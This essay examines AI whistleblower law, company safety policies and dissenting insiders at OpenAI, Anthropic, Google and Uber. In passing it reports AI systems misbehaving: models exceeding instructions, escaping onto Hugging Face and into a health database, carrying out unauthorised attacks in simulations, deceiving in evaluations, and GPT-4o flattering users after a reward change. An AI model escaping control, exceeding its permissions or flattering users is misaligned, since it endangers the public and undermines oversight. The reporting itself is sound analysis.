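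SB 53's coverage is narrow, though. A software engineer who notices a danger may not qualify for protection, because assessing risk isn't part of the job. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted the attack on Hugging Face exactly might have struggled to show that the danger was that large. The law also doesn't protect anyone for talking to reporters.

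In the European Union, a directive from 2019 protects a much wider range of people, and the AI Act extends that protection to those who report breaches of the Act. A company that punishes someone who has made a report must show that it had another reason. A person can go public if the authorities fail to act or there is an imminent danger. But the report has to concern a breach, so somebody who thinks a lawful release is reckless gets less help. It is also unclear how much the directive could protect an engineer employed in San Francisco, where many of the relevant decisions are made.

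The proposed US law would fill the largest gap by covering serious dangers that are not yet illegal. Using the Hugging Face attack as their example, Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether any current federal law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and told a government body. New York is the only state they name that protects more than reports of lawbreaking.

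Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups that wrote in support to the chairman of the committee handling the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. According to The Legal 500, the bill gives a worker six years to file a claim. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026) describes the remedies for retaliation.

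*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If the whistleblower bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, Grassley will have to reintroduce it. A federal law could also weaken what California has done. A draft House bill from June, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections but would override state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026).

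None of the three would require a company to delay a launch while it investigates a report. They protect the person who raises the objection and in some cases require someone to answer it, but the company still decides what to do.

### Company policies, and what reviewers make of them

A company can go further than the law requires. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms their right to go to government agencies. Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in the version from the same month, with a route to the board if the report concerned the official in charge. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause existed.

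Anthropic's promise covers breaches of a written policy, but a dissenter may think the policy itself is too weak. The two OpenAI employees who emailed about monitoring would have needed a way to say that a test was dangerous even if it broke no rule.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published grades that a panel of outside experts gave seven AI companies. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Anthropic also did best in the category that includes whistleblowing. The grades cover much more than the treatment of dissenters, but the institute singled out whistleblowing policies as a weakness. OpenAI was then the only one of the seven that had published its full policy, and it did so after the scandal over its exit agreements.

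These grades predate both SB 53 and the dismissals of October 2026, and they depend heavily on documents. To judge whether a policy works in practice, reviewers would need to know how many concerns staff raised, how quickly they got answers and how often the company changed its plans. SB 53 will help a little from 2027, when California's attorney general must start publishing an anonymised annual summary of the reports employees make under the law.

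### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a good test of this view because safety concerns prevailed. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped the plan after researchers flagged problems during testing. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name.

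Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less likely than earlier ones to give up when a task became hard, but it exceeded its instructions and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe. OpenAI also wanted to sell that persistence, since it had designed the model for long tasks with little supervision.

Nobody has reported that an executive wanted to release the model and lost the argument. There may have been no dissenter, only testers who reported their results to someone with the authority to act on them. If so, the procedure worked as its supporters would hope, without anyone having to write to the company's president or risk their shares.

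Events outside the testing process could also explain the decision. By late September the public knew about the attack on Hugging Face and about another OpenAI model that had got into an Australian health database. OpenAI had also paused much of the work on its most powerful models after an agent in training got online on 20 September, and Altman had just joined calls for a slower pace. If OpenAI had released a model it knew tended to exceed its instructions, it would have found it very hard to defend itself after the next incident. Its executives had been less cautious when the two employees complained, before any of this was public.

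But the Hugging Face attack alone did not stop OpenAI from releasing powerful models. In early September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it considered capable of finding new security flaws and developing attacks without human help. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found this model more likely than two earlier ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. That sounds like the kind of failure that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Either the two models differed on tests that OpenAI hasn't described, or the company became stricter during September.

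The cancellation probably cost OpenAI money, but the company still had an alternative to sell going into its annual developer conference. On 29 September, the day after news of the cancellation, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, at a fifth of Astra's price.

Procedure and public incidents may both help explain why OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. After the company had to withdraw its overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, it said it would treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. If reviewers applied that rule to GPT-6.1 Astra, they were following a procedure that OpenAI had adopted because of a public embarrassment. This is close to Robinson's complaint that the company learns from each failure only after it has happened.

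OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, with evidence that it set the standard before seeing the results. Sticking to that standard will be harder if another model fails the same evaluations when a rival is about to launch and OpenAI has nothing else to sell.

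## Are the real dissenters the people who built the systems?

As far as anyone has reported, the people who flagged the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra were researchers running tests. In fiction, the warning would have come from the person who designed the model. Real AI companies have no single architect, since hundreds of people work on a large model, but they do have senior researchers whose methods made the models possible. Several of them have objected to how their employers behaved. (Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper, studied the risks of large language models and did not build them.)

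These senior researchers mostly questioned a chief executive's honesty or objected to how little effort the company put into safety. Nobody has shown that any of them warned an employer that a particular system would fail in a particular way and was overruled.

### Ilya Sutskever's memo

Ilya Sutskever comes closest to the fictional architect. In 2012 he helped build the image-recognition program that led much of the field to adopt neural networks. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was its chief scientist when it released ChatGPT. In autumn 2023 he sent a 52-page memo about Sam Altman to members of the company's board. On 17 November he and three other directors dismissed Altman, who returned within five days.

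Much of what the public knows about the memo comes from Musk v. OpenAI, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its non-profit purpose. Sutskever testified under oath in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025 and in court on 11 May 2026.

In the deposition, Sutskever confirmed that the first page of his memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman and had been considering this for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions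 disappear. A second memo, about Greg Brockman, was still with lawyers when Sutskever testified.

Lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo because a rival billionaire was suing over the company's corporate structure, not because a disaster had followed it.

The directors' complaint was mainly about candour. Toner told an interviewer that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it outright (Fortune, 2024). She denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she told the court there was no single cause, but a pattern that included his resistance to oversight. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development,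 had led to it. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip that review, according to Futurism. Sutskever's memo had a section on what seems to be the same episode, involving the model GPT-4 Turbo. If Murati is right, OpenAI's chief executive gave a false account of a safety check, which matters even if the model was harmless.

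Sutskever's evidence about it was second-hand. He said in the deposition that he had heard the story from Murati and had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

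Murati had also given him most or all of the screenshots in the memo, so her testimony can't independently confirm its claims. Toner's account is better evidence because she was describing her own dealings with Altman while she was a director.

Sutskever did draw a conclusion about safety from this. According to Fortune (2025), he said in 2023 that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AGI safely. His argument is reasonable, because a board can't supervise a dangerous technology if it can't trust what the chief executive tells it. But it isn't a prediction of any specific failure,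 so neither an accident at OpenAI nor a good safety record would by itself settle whether he was right.

Sutskever also doesn't fit the role of the overruled insider very well, because the directors did what he wanted. The opposition came afterwards from the staff, when more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They hadn't seen Sutskever's memo, and the board had told the public little more than that Altman was "not consistently candid". Sutskever said in his deposition that he hadn't expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He then signed the letter himself, and later testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Most of the people who had built OpenAI's models therefore publicly sided with Altman.

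The trial did not settle who was right. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026). Altman had told the jurors that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Even a verdict for Musk would have concerned the company's non-profit structure, without showing that every accusation in Sutskever's memo was true.

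Sutskever's finances make him a somewhat more credible witness. He told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, so he stood to lose a lot by damaging the company. But he now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, and some of the conduct he complained about had affected him personally. In one section of the memo, he accused Altman of telling him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

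### Jan Leike and the promised computing power

Jan Leike's objection was about safety from the start. He was a builder too, having helped lead OpenAI's work on training models with human feedback, a technique that made ChatGPT follow instructions. In July 2023 he and Sutskever took charge of the new superalignment team, to which OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power.

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, according to Lawfare. Explaining his departure on X, Leike said he had been disagreeing with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time and that his team had been "struggling for compute" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

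Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* (2024) reports that OpenAI defended its safety work. But Altman didn't really contest Leike's criticism. He praised Leike and wrote that he agreed the company had a lot more to do.

The complaint about computing power is the easiest part to check, at least in principle. Fortune reported later that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. If so, the team asked for something specific that the company had promised in public, and people with the authority to provide it refused.

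However, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving safety research a shrinking share of its computing power. The promise covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. If a company has 100 units, sets aside 20 and doubles its total every year, it will have 800 units three years later, and the 20 will be 2.5% of them. Fortune's sources said that the team got less than it was promised anyway, and OpenAI has not published figures that would show whether they were right.

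Other departures seem to support Leike, but the number of resignations can't show how many people shared his reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of OpenAI's staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. The article named eight of them, including John Schulman, a co-founder who had led much of the work on ChatGPT. Schulman, who joined Anthropic, wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for safety research, and that OpenAI's leaders were very committed to it. He may have been polite, or his experience may have differed from Leike's.

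The events of 2026 fit Leike's general complaint well. Executives answered a request for better monitoring by pointing to the release schedule, and the attack on Hugging Face later began in tests without the relevant monitors. In his resignation posts, Leike had listed eight subjects that he said deserved much more of the company's effort, including monitoring and security. The list also included "safety" and "societal impact", which are broad enough to cover almost any scandal at an AI company. He was right that OpenAI was neglecting at least one of the eight, if the company's own account of the attack is accurate. But a larger superalignment team might not have prevented the attack, because its job was long-term research and other people ran the tests.

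Leike wanted more resources for safety, and when he didn't get them he went to Anthropic to do similar work. This is much more ordinary than a warning that a system will fail. Every large organisation has disputes over budgets, and the losing team can nearly always say that its work was essential. This dispute is unusual because the company had made a public promise, which outsiders can hold it to.

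### Dario Amodei, who left and then had to decide

Dario Amodei founded Anthropic, the company Leike joined, with six former OpenAI colleagues, including his sister Daniela. He had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two forerunners of ChatGPT, before leaving at the end of 2020.

Amodei has denied the common story that he and his colleagues left because they disliked OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, or commercial products in general. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said that the group had a different view of how to build powerful AI carefully, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when they could carry out their own. He had told Fortune in 2023 that the group strongly believed that models would keep improving with more computing power,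 and that they would also need safety work.

He also described it as a matter of trust in a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, saying that it is no use working on safety for leaders who aren't honest or whose motives aren't sincere.

Sutskever gave a less flattering account in his memo. He wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he criticised Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. In his deposition, Sutskever said he didn't know the exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. Amodei could have wanted more power because he thought he would use it more safely. Outsiders can't separate his desire for power from his concern for safety, and he may not have been able to either.

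None of these accounts mentions a model that Amodei asked OpenAI to hold back. He was certainly a dissenter, but the argument he evidently lost was about who should run the company and how.

At Anthropic he became the person who receives such objections. In 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. This was roughly what a dissenter at any AI company would want, because it settled some decisions in advance instead of leaving them to executives who might be under pressure.

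Anthropic withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026. Under the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over them. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and to be more open about its decisions.

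*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the exchange in more detail. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because falling behind would be bad for safety. It turned some of its requirements, such as a demanding standard of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk of its models and a list of non-binding safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's safety measures if they are more effective and don't cost much more. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not weaken any measure already in place, but describes its own initial reaction as "rather negative".

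Other critics were harsher. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything.

Senior people at Anthropic defended the change. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, also argued for it publicly. Public statements are weak evidence of what the rest of the staff thought, since an employee who agrees with the company risks nothing by saying so. Jacob Coxon's resignation that September, and the support he got from colleagues, suggest that some staff wanted more caution.

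Anthropic argues, reasonably, that if a careful company stops and three careless ones don't, the careless ones will have the most powerful models. But competition was just as real in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when stopping would hurt the company. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the old policy would ever have forced a pause. The change therefore isn't an overruled warning, though it does show dissenters relaxing their standards once they had competitors.

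Amodei's career tests, better than most, fiction's assumption that the architect who was right would also have run the company well, because he got to run one. He still says many of the things a dissenter would say, and in September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down. But he has also concluded that his company can't promise to do so by itself. Anyone who blames greedy executives has to explain why one of the best-known safety dissenters, with his own company and a board he helped to design, ended up reasoning much as his former employers did. Power may have changed him, but competition is at least as likely an explanation.

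### Google's builders, for caution and against it

Geoffrey Hinton has the best claim to have built the foundations of modern AI. He worked on neural networks for decades when few others believed in them, supervised Sutskever as a student, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75, and told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work.

Many people took this for the familiar story, and Hinton corrected them the same day. He wrote on Twitter that he had not left in order to criticise Google, which had "acted very responsibly", but so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how it affected the company. He has never said that he asked Google to stop a product and that it refused. He was a famous builder with a frightening warning, but he wasn't overruled. (He did later say he was particularly proud that one of his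 students had fired Sam Altman.)

Hinton told the Times that until the previous year Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology, careful not to release something that might do harm. Two other people who built AI systems at Google had found that caution maddening.

Noam Shazeer and seven others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. His colleague Daniel De Freitas had started a chatbot as a side project, which Google announced in 2020 as Meena and which later became LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to let the public try it, and pushed to build it into Google's voice assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives had refused, partly because the program didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness.

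Shazeer circulated a memo inside Google titled "Meena Eats the World", in which he predicted how dominant such models would become. In late 2021, when Google still wouldn't release the chatbot, he and De Freitas quit. A year later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which quickly became very popular, and Google hurried to produce a rival.

Their story has almost every part of the fictional pattern. Brilliant builders foresaw the future, cautious managers overruled them, a memo survives, and the builders turned out to be right. The only difference is that they objected to too much caution, so they weren't dissenting insiders. But they show that knowing a system deeply can just as easily make a builder impatient to release it.

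Shazeer and De Freitas founded Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional heroes, romantic partners and other characters. Shazeer later said in an interview that "there's just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". The service opened to the public in September 2022, and many of its users were teenagers.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, both its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the product was dangerously designed, that it had drawn her son into an emotional and sexualised relationship, and that the company had failed to warn parents. Families in other states also sued. In a Texas case, parents alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time,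 a chatbot told him it could understand why children kill their parents.

Character.AI denied liability and argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. Google said it had played no part in designing or running the product. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. That November Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, on terms they did not publish. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and a settlement is not an admission that it did.

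Google's managers refused to release a chatbot on safety grounds, its makers released one elsewhere, and families say that children died as a result. These deaths do not prove that the managers were right. Google refused to release a general conversational program, while Character.AI trained its own models and built them into a product meant for role-play and companionship. A cautious version of LaMDA inside a voice assistant might have hurt nobody. The managers' reported objection was also about safety and fairness in general, with no mention of children becoming attached to an invented character.

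Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had less excuse for surprise. "LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications", a Google paper that both men co-wrote, warned in January 2022 that people might come to treat such a system as if it were human. By then the two had left Google to build one that encouraged people to do so. Google's caution didn't last either. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, it paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehire both men.

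## Did the warning name the failure that followed?

Google's general worries about LaMDA are hard to match with the deaths linked to Character.AI. Two other warnings can be compared more closely with the failures that followed. In March 2018 a manager at Uber sent executives a detailed email about the dangers of the company's self-driving cars, and five days later one of the cars killed a pedestrian. In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers said that a new version of ChatGPT "felt" slightly off, and within days the company withdrew it because it flattered users.

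### Robbie Miller's email

Robbie Miller was a manager in the group that ran road tests for Uber's self-driving unit. On 13 March 2018 he sent an 890-word email to Eric Meyhofer, who led the unit, Jon Thomason, its vice-president for software, and five other executives and lawyers. The email became public that December in The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (2018). When Miller wrote the email, he was a dissenting insider rather than a whistleblower, because he was writing to his own bosses.

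He wrote that a car was damaged almost every other day in February, and that the cars should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles". According to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018), he blamed both the technology and the operators who sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. He said that operators often didn't pay attention and that Uber rarely dismissed them for repeated bad driving. Corbett (2018), in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, quotes him as saying that several operators "appear to not have been properly vetted or trained" and that the unit needed "a culture rooted in safety". The trade site Smart Cities Dive reports that he also said operators had to take control every one to three miles.

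Miller also gave examples. One car had driven along the pavement until the operator belatedly stepped in, and senior staff ignored the incident for days. In November 2017 another had nearly caused a crash. Miller wrote a report and urged colleagues to investigate, but someone told him that "incidents like that happen all of the time", according to the technology publisher Packt.

He asked Uber to put two operators in each car, as Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* (2018) reports. Uber had used two until the previous autumn. Its rival Cruise still used two, according to Fortune (2019).

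A colleague said that none of the seven recipients replied and that Miller resigned three days after sending the email. He may not have resigned in protest, since Gizmodo Australia reports that he was leaving for another job.

### How the car hit Elaine Herzberg

At about 10 p.m. on Sunday 18 March, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's self-driving system approached at 44 mph. Its only operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone.

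The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", its label for unknown objects, before switching to "bicycle". After each switch it disregarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber's engineers also had not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

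With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that the car would hit Herzberg. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because engineers worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. If a crash was still unavoidable after that second, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gently. Vasquez had looked down for five of the last six seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

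The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off during tests because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The system would have avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### The email compared with the findings

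| What Miller wrote | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| Cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles, and one suffered damage nearly every other day in February. | Uber's records listed 37 incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. In two of them, Uber's car struck something. |
| Several operators seemed poorly vetted or trained. | Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training. Her experience and knowledge were not factors. |
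| Operators often didn't pay attention. | Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause of the crash. |
| Repeated infractions rarely led to dismissal. | Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in 11 months and dismissed nine. It rarely checked its videos of operators. |
| Each car should have two operators. | Removing the second operator took away a layer of safety. |
| The technology caused some of the accidents. | The software misclassified Herzberg, disregarded her earlier positions and delayed braking. |
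| The unit needed a culture rooted in safety. | An inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. |

Miller's claim about accidents is the hardest to reconcile with the official record. In 33 of the 37 incidents, another vehicle hit Uber's car, usually from behind. In two more, a passer-by vandalised it. Uber's cars hit only a bent bollard and a parked car, the latter while an operator was steering. Miller's claim of damage nearly every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone. He may have counted scrapes during manual driving or damage too minor for these records, or the records may have been incomplete. In any case, the number of damaged cars is a poor measure of the risk to pedestrians.

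Miller was only partly right about vetting and training, at least in Vasquez's case. Uber taught operators to watch for jaywalkers and used motorised dummies for practice. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no disciplinary record and had won a performance reward at the end of 2017. But she never had the drug test that Uber's policy required before hiring. Investigators found no sign that drugs or tiredness affected her driving, so the missed test supports Miller's general complaint but doesn't explain the crash.

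His remark about discipline turned out to matter more. Uber's rules called for dismissing any operator who used a phone while operating a car, but Uber retrained half of those it caught instead. It had a camera pointed at every operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's footage before the crash. According to True Story Award's *I'm the Operator*, a profile of Vasquez, she drove out of the garage that night past a poster of a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait". She knew about the rule but had little reason to think anyone would enforce it.

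In his email, Miller said the technology was causing accidents, but he did not identify the software's faults. He did not say that the software disregarded an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, or that it would wait a second before braking. He also did not mention that the Volvo's automatic emergency braking was disabled.

Even so, Miller's warning largely named the failure that followed. He told executives that operators weren't paying attention, that Uber wasn't dealing with it and that one operator per car was too few. Five days later, an inattentive operator who was working alone, and whom Uber had not been checking, failed to stop her car. Miller was right about the human failure, which the investigators considered the probable cause, but he didn't foresee the technical one.

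Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, wrote in 2019 that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". By then he had read a full investigation, and the hindsight experiments suggest that most people in his position would say much the same. Miller's email is better evidence that the crash was predictable, because he wrote it beforehand.

### Would a second operator have saved her?

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It did not find that a second operator would have prevented her death.

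A second operator would have had less time to act than a driver, because the passenger seat had no brake pedal. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver would have had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. That would have left very little time for a passenger to notice Herzberg and shout, and for Vasquez to look up and hit the brake.

But the car did not have to stop completely for Herzberg to survive. At 44 mph, it covered about 65 feet a second. With the braking force police measured at the scene, braking fully from 65 feet away would have slowed it to about 13 mph by the time it reached her. People usually survive being hit at that speed. She might also have had time to get out of the way.

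The second operator's job gives more reason for doubt. Before the autumn of 2017, the person in the passenger seat was an "event tagger", who used a laptop to monitor the car's route and note anything unusual. If Uber had restored that arrangement, the tagger might have been looking at the laptop when Herzberg stepped into the car's lane.

People are also bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green, a human-factors specialist, argues that after 72 routine trips round the route, Vasquez was bound to become less vigilant. He thinks the investigators were inconsistent to accept this and still name her as the probable cause. If he is right, a second operator would eventually have become less vigilant too.

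Two bored operators are still safer than one if they don't always look away at the same time. Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time that the car was moving. If two operators each looked down that often, independently of each other, both would be looking down about 12% of the time. They might distract each other, which would raise the figure, but Vasquez would have found it awkward to watch television for 39 minutes beside a colleague. The investigators similarly said that a second person would have reminded her of her responsibilities.

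A second operator would therefore probably have saved Herzberg or reduced her injuries, more by keeping Vasquez off her phone than by shouting a warning in time. Uber seems to have agreed, because when it resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and made both responsible for watching the road. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

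### Was five days long enough to refuse?

Miller sent his email on a Tuesday and Herzberg died that Sunday, so the recipients had three full working days in between to act. An executive might reasonably take longer to check claims about accident rates, consult the people who ran the tests and decide how to change their shifts. The email went to seven people, so each could have assumed that another was dealing with it.

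Uber could still have acted quickly. Its Tempe centre had 254 operators for 40 cars, so it could have put two in each car by sending out fewer cars. It could also have paused testing while someone looked into Miller's claims. On 19 March, the day after the crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city where it operated.

Uber told investigators that it had moved to one operator per car because a new tablet made the notes easier to record and because the change let it put more test cars on the road. Going back to two would have slowed testing by taking some of those cars off the road, but Uber could have managed that for a week while it investigated.

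"Unanswered" is a fairer description of Miller's email than "refused". The executives kept testing without making the change he asked for, so they overruled his warning in a literal sense, but three days of silence is weak evidence that anyone had decided against him. His report on the near-crash in November 2017 is better evidence that Uber disregarded warnings. Colleagues had about four months to act on it, and by his account the response was that such things were normal.

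Uber's later conduct doesn't settle whether the warning named the failure that followed. The company told Fortune that the information in the email had been part of an internal safety review, as Corbett reports, but that review came after the crash. Uber also introduced a system that lets any employee in the self-driving unit report a concern and ask for testing to stop. If that system had existed in March, Miller could have formally requested a pause, and his request would have been harder to leave unanswered.

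### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024 led to complaints inside the company about rushed safety testing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and reassured people who needed someone to disagree with them.

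Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) gives some examples. One user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another said that after an hour of conversation, ChatGPT was insisting they were a messenger from God. The brief also describes a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot and died after charging at police with a knife, but it presents his case as an example of the wider danger and does not attribute it to this update.

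According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores each of the model's answers during reinforcement learning by combining several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how that could change the model's behaviour. Suppose a user plans to spend their savings on a hopeless business. A candid answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, because people dislike bad news. A flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The candid answer wins on the main signal alone, but if user ratings count for 30% of the total, it gets 6.8 and the flattering one gets 6.9. The model will then learn to flatter, even though the main signal still counts for more than twice as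 much as the ratings.

OpenAI believed something like this had happened. It said several changes, including how the model used memory and recent data, had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and it has not published the weights.

### What the testers said

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also tested for safety, mostly for harm that a malicious user might do. In an A/B test, it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users liked the new version.

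Experienced staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had published rules against the model flattering people, but it did not require models to be tested for sycophancy before release.

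The update had done well in the measurements, but a few testers had a bad feeling about it, and managers had to decide whether to hold it back. They launched it. By Sunday 27 April they could see that it wasn't behaving as they wanted, and that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

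The testers don't get full credit for a correct prediction because, on this account, they never said what was wrong. They would have seemed equally right if the model had turned out to be rude or long-winded. OpenAI wrote that their remarks had been "hinting at something important", but it wrote this a week after the launch, when the problem was already known. By then it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in a year, and it hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about the others.

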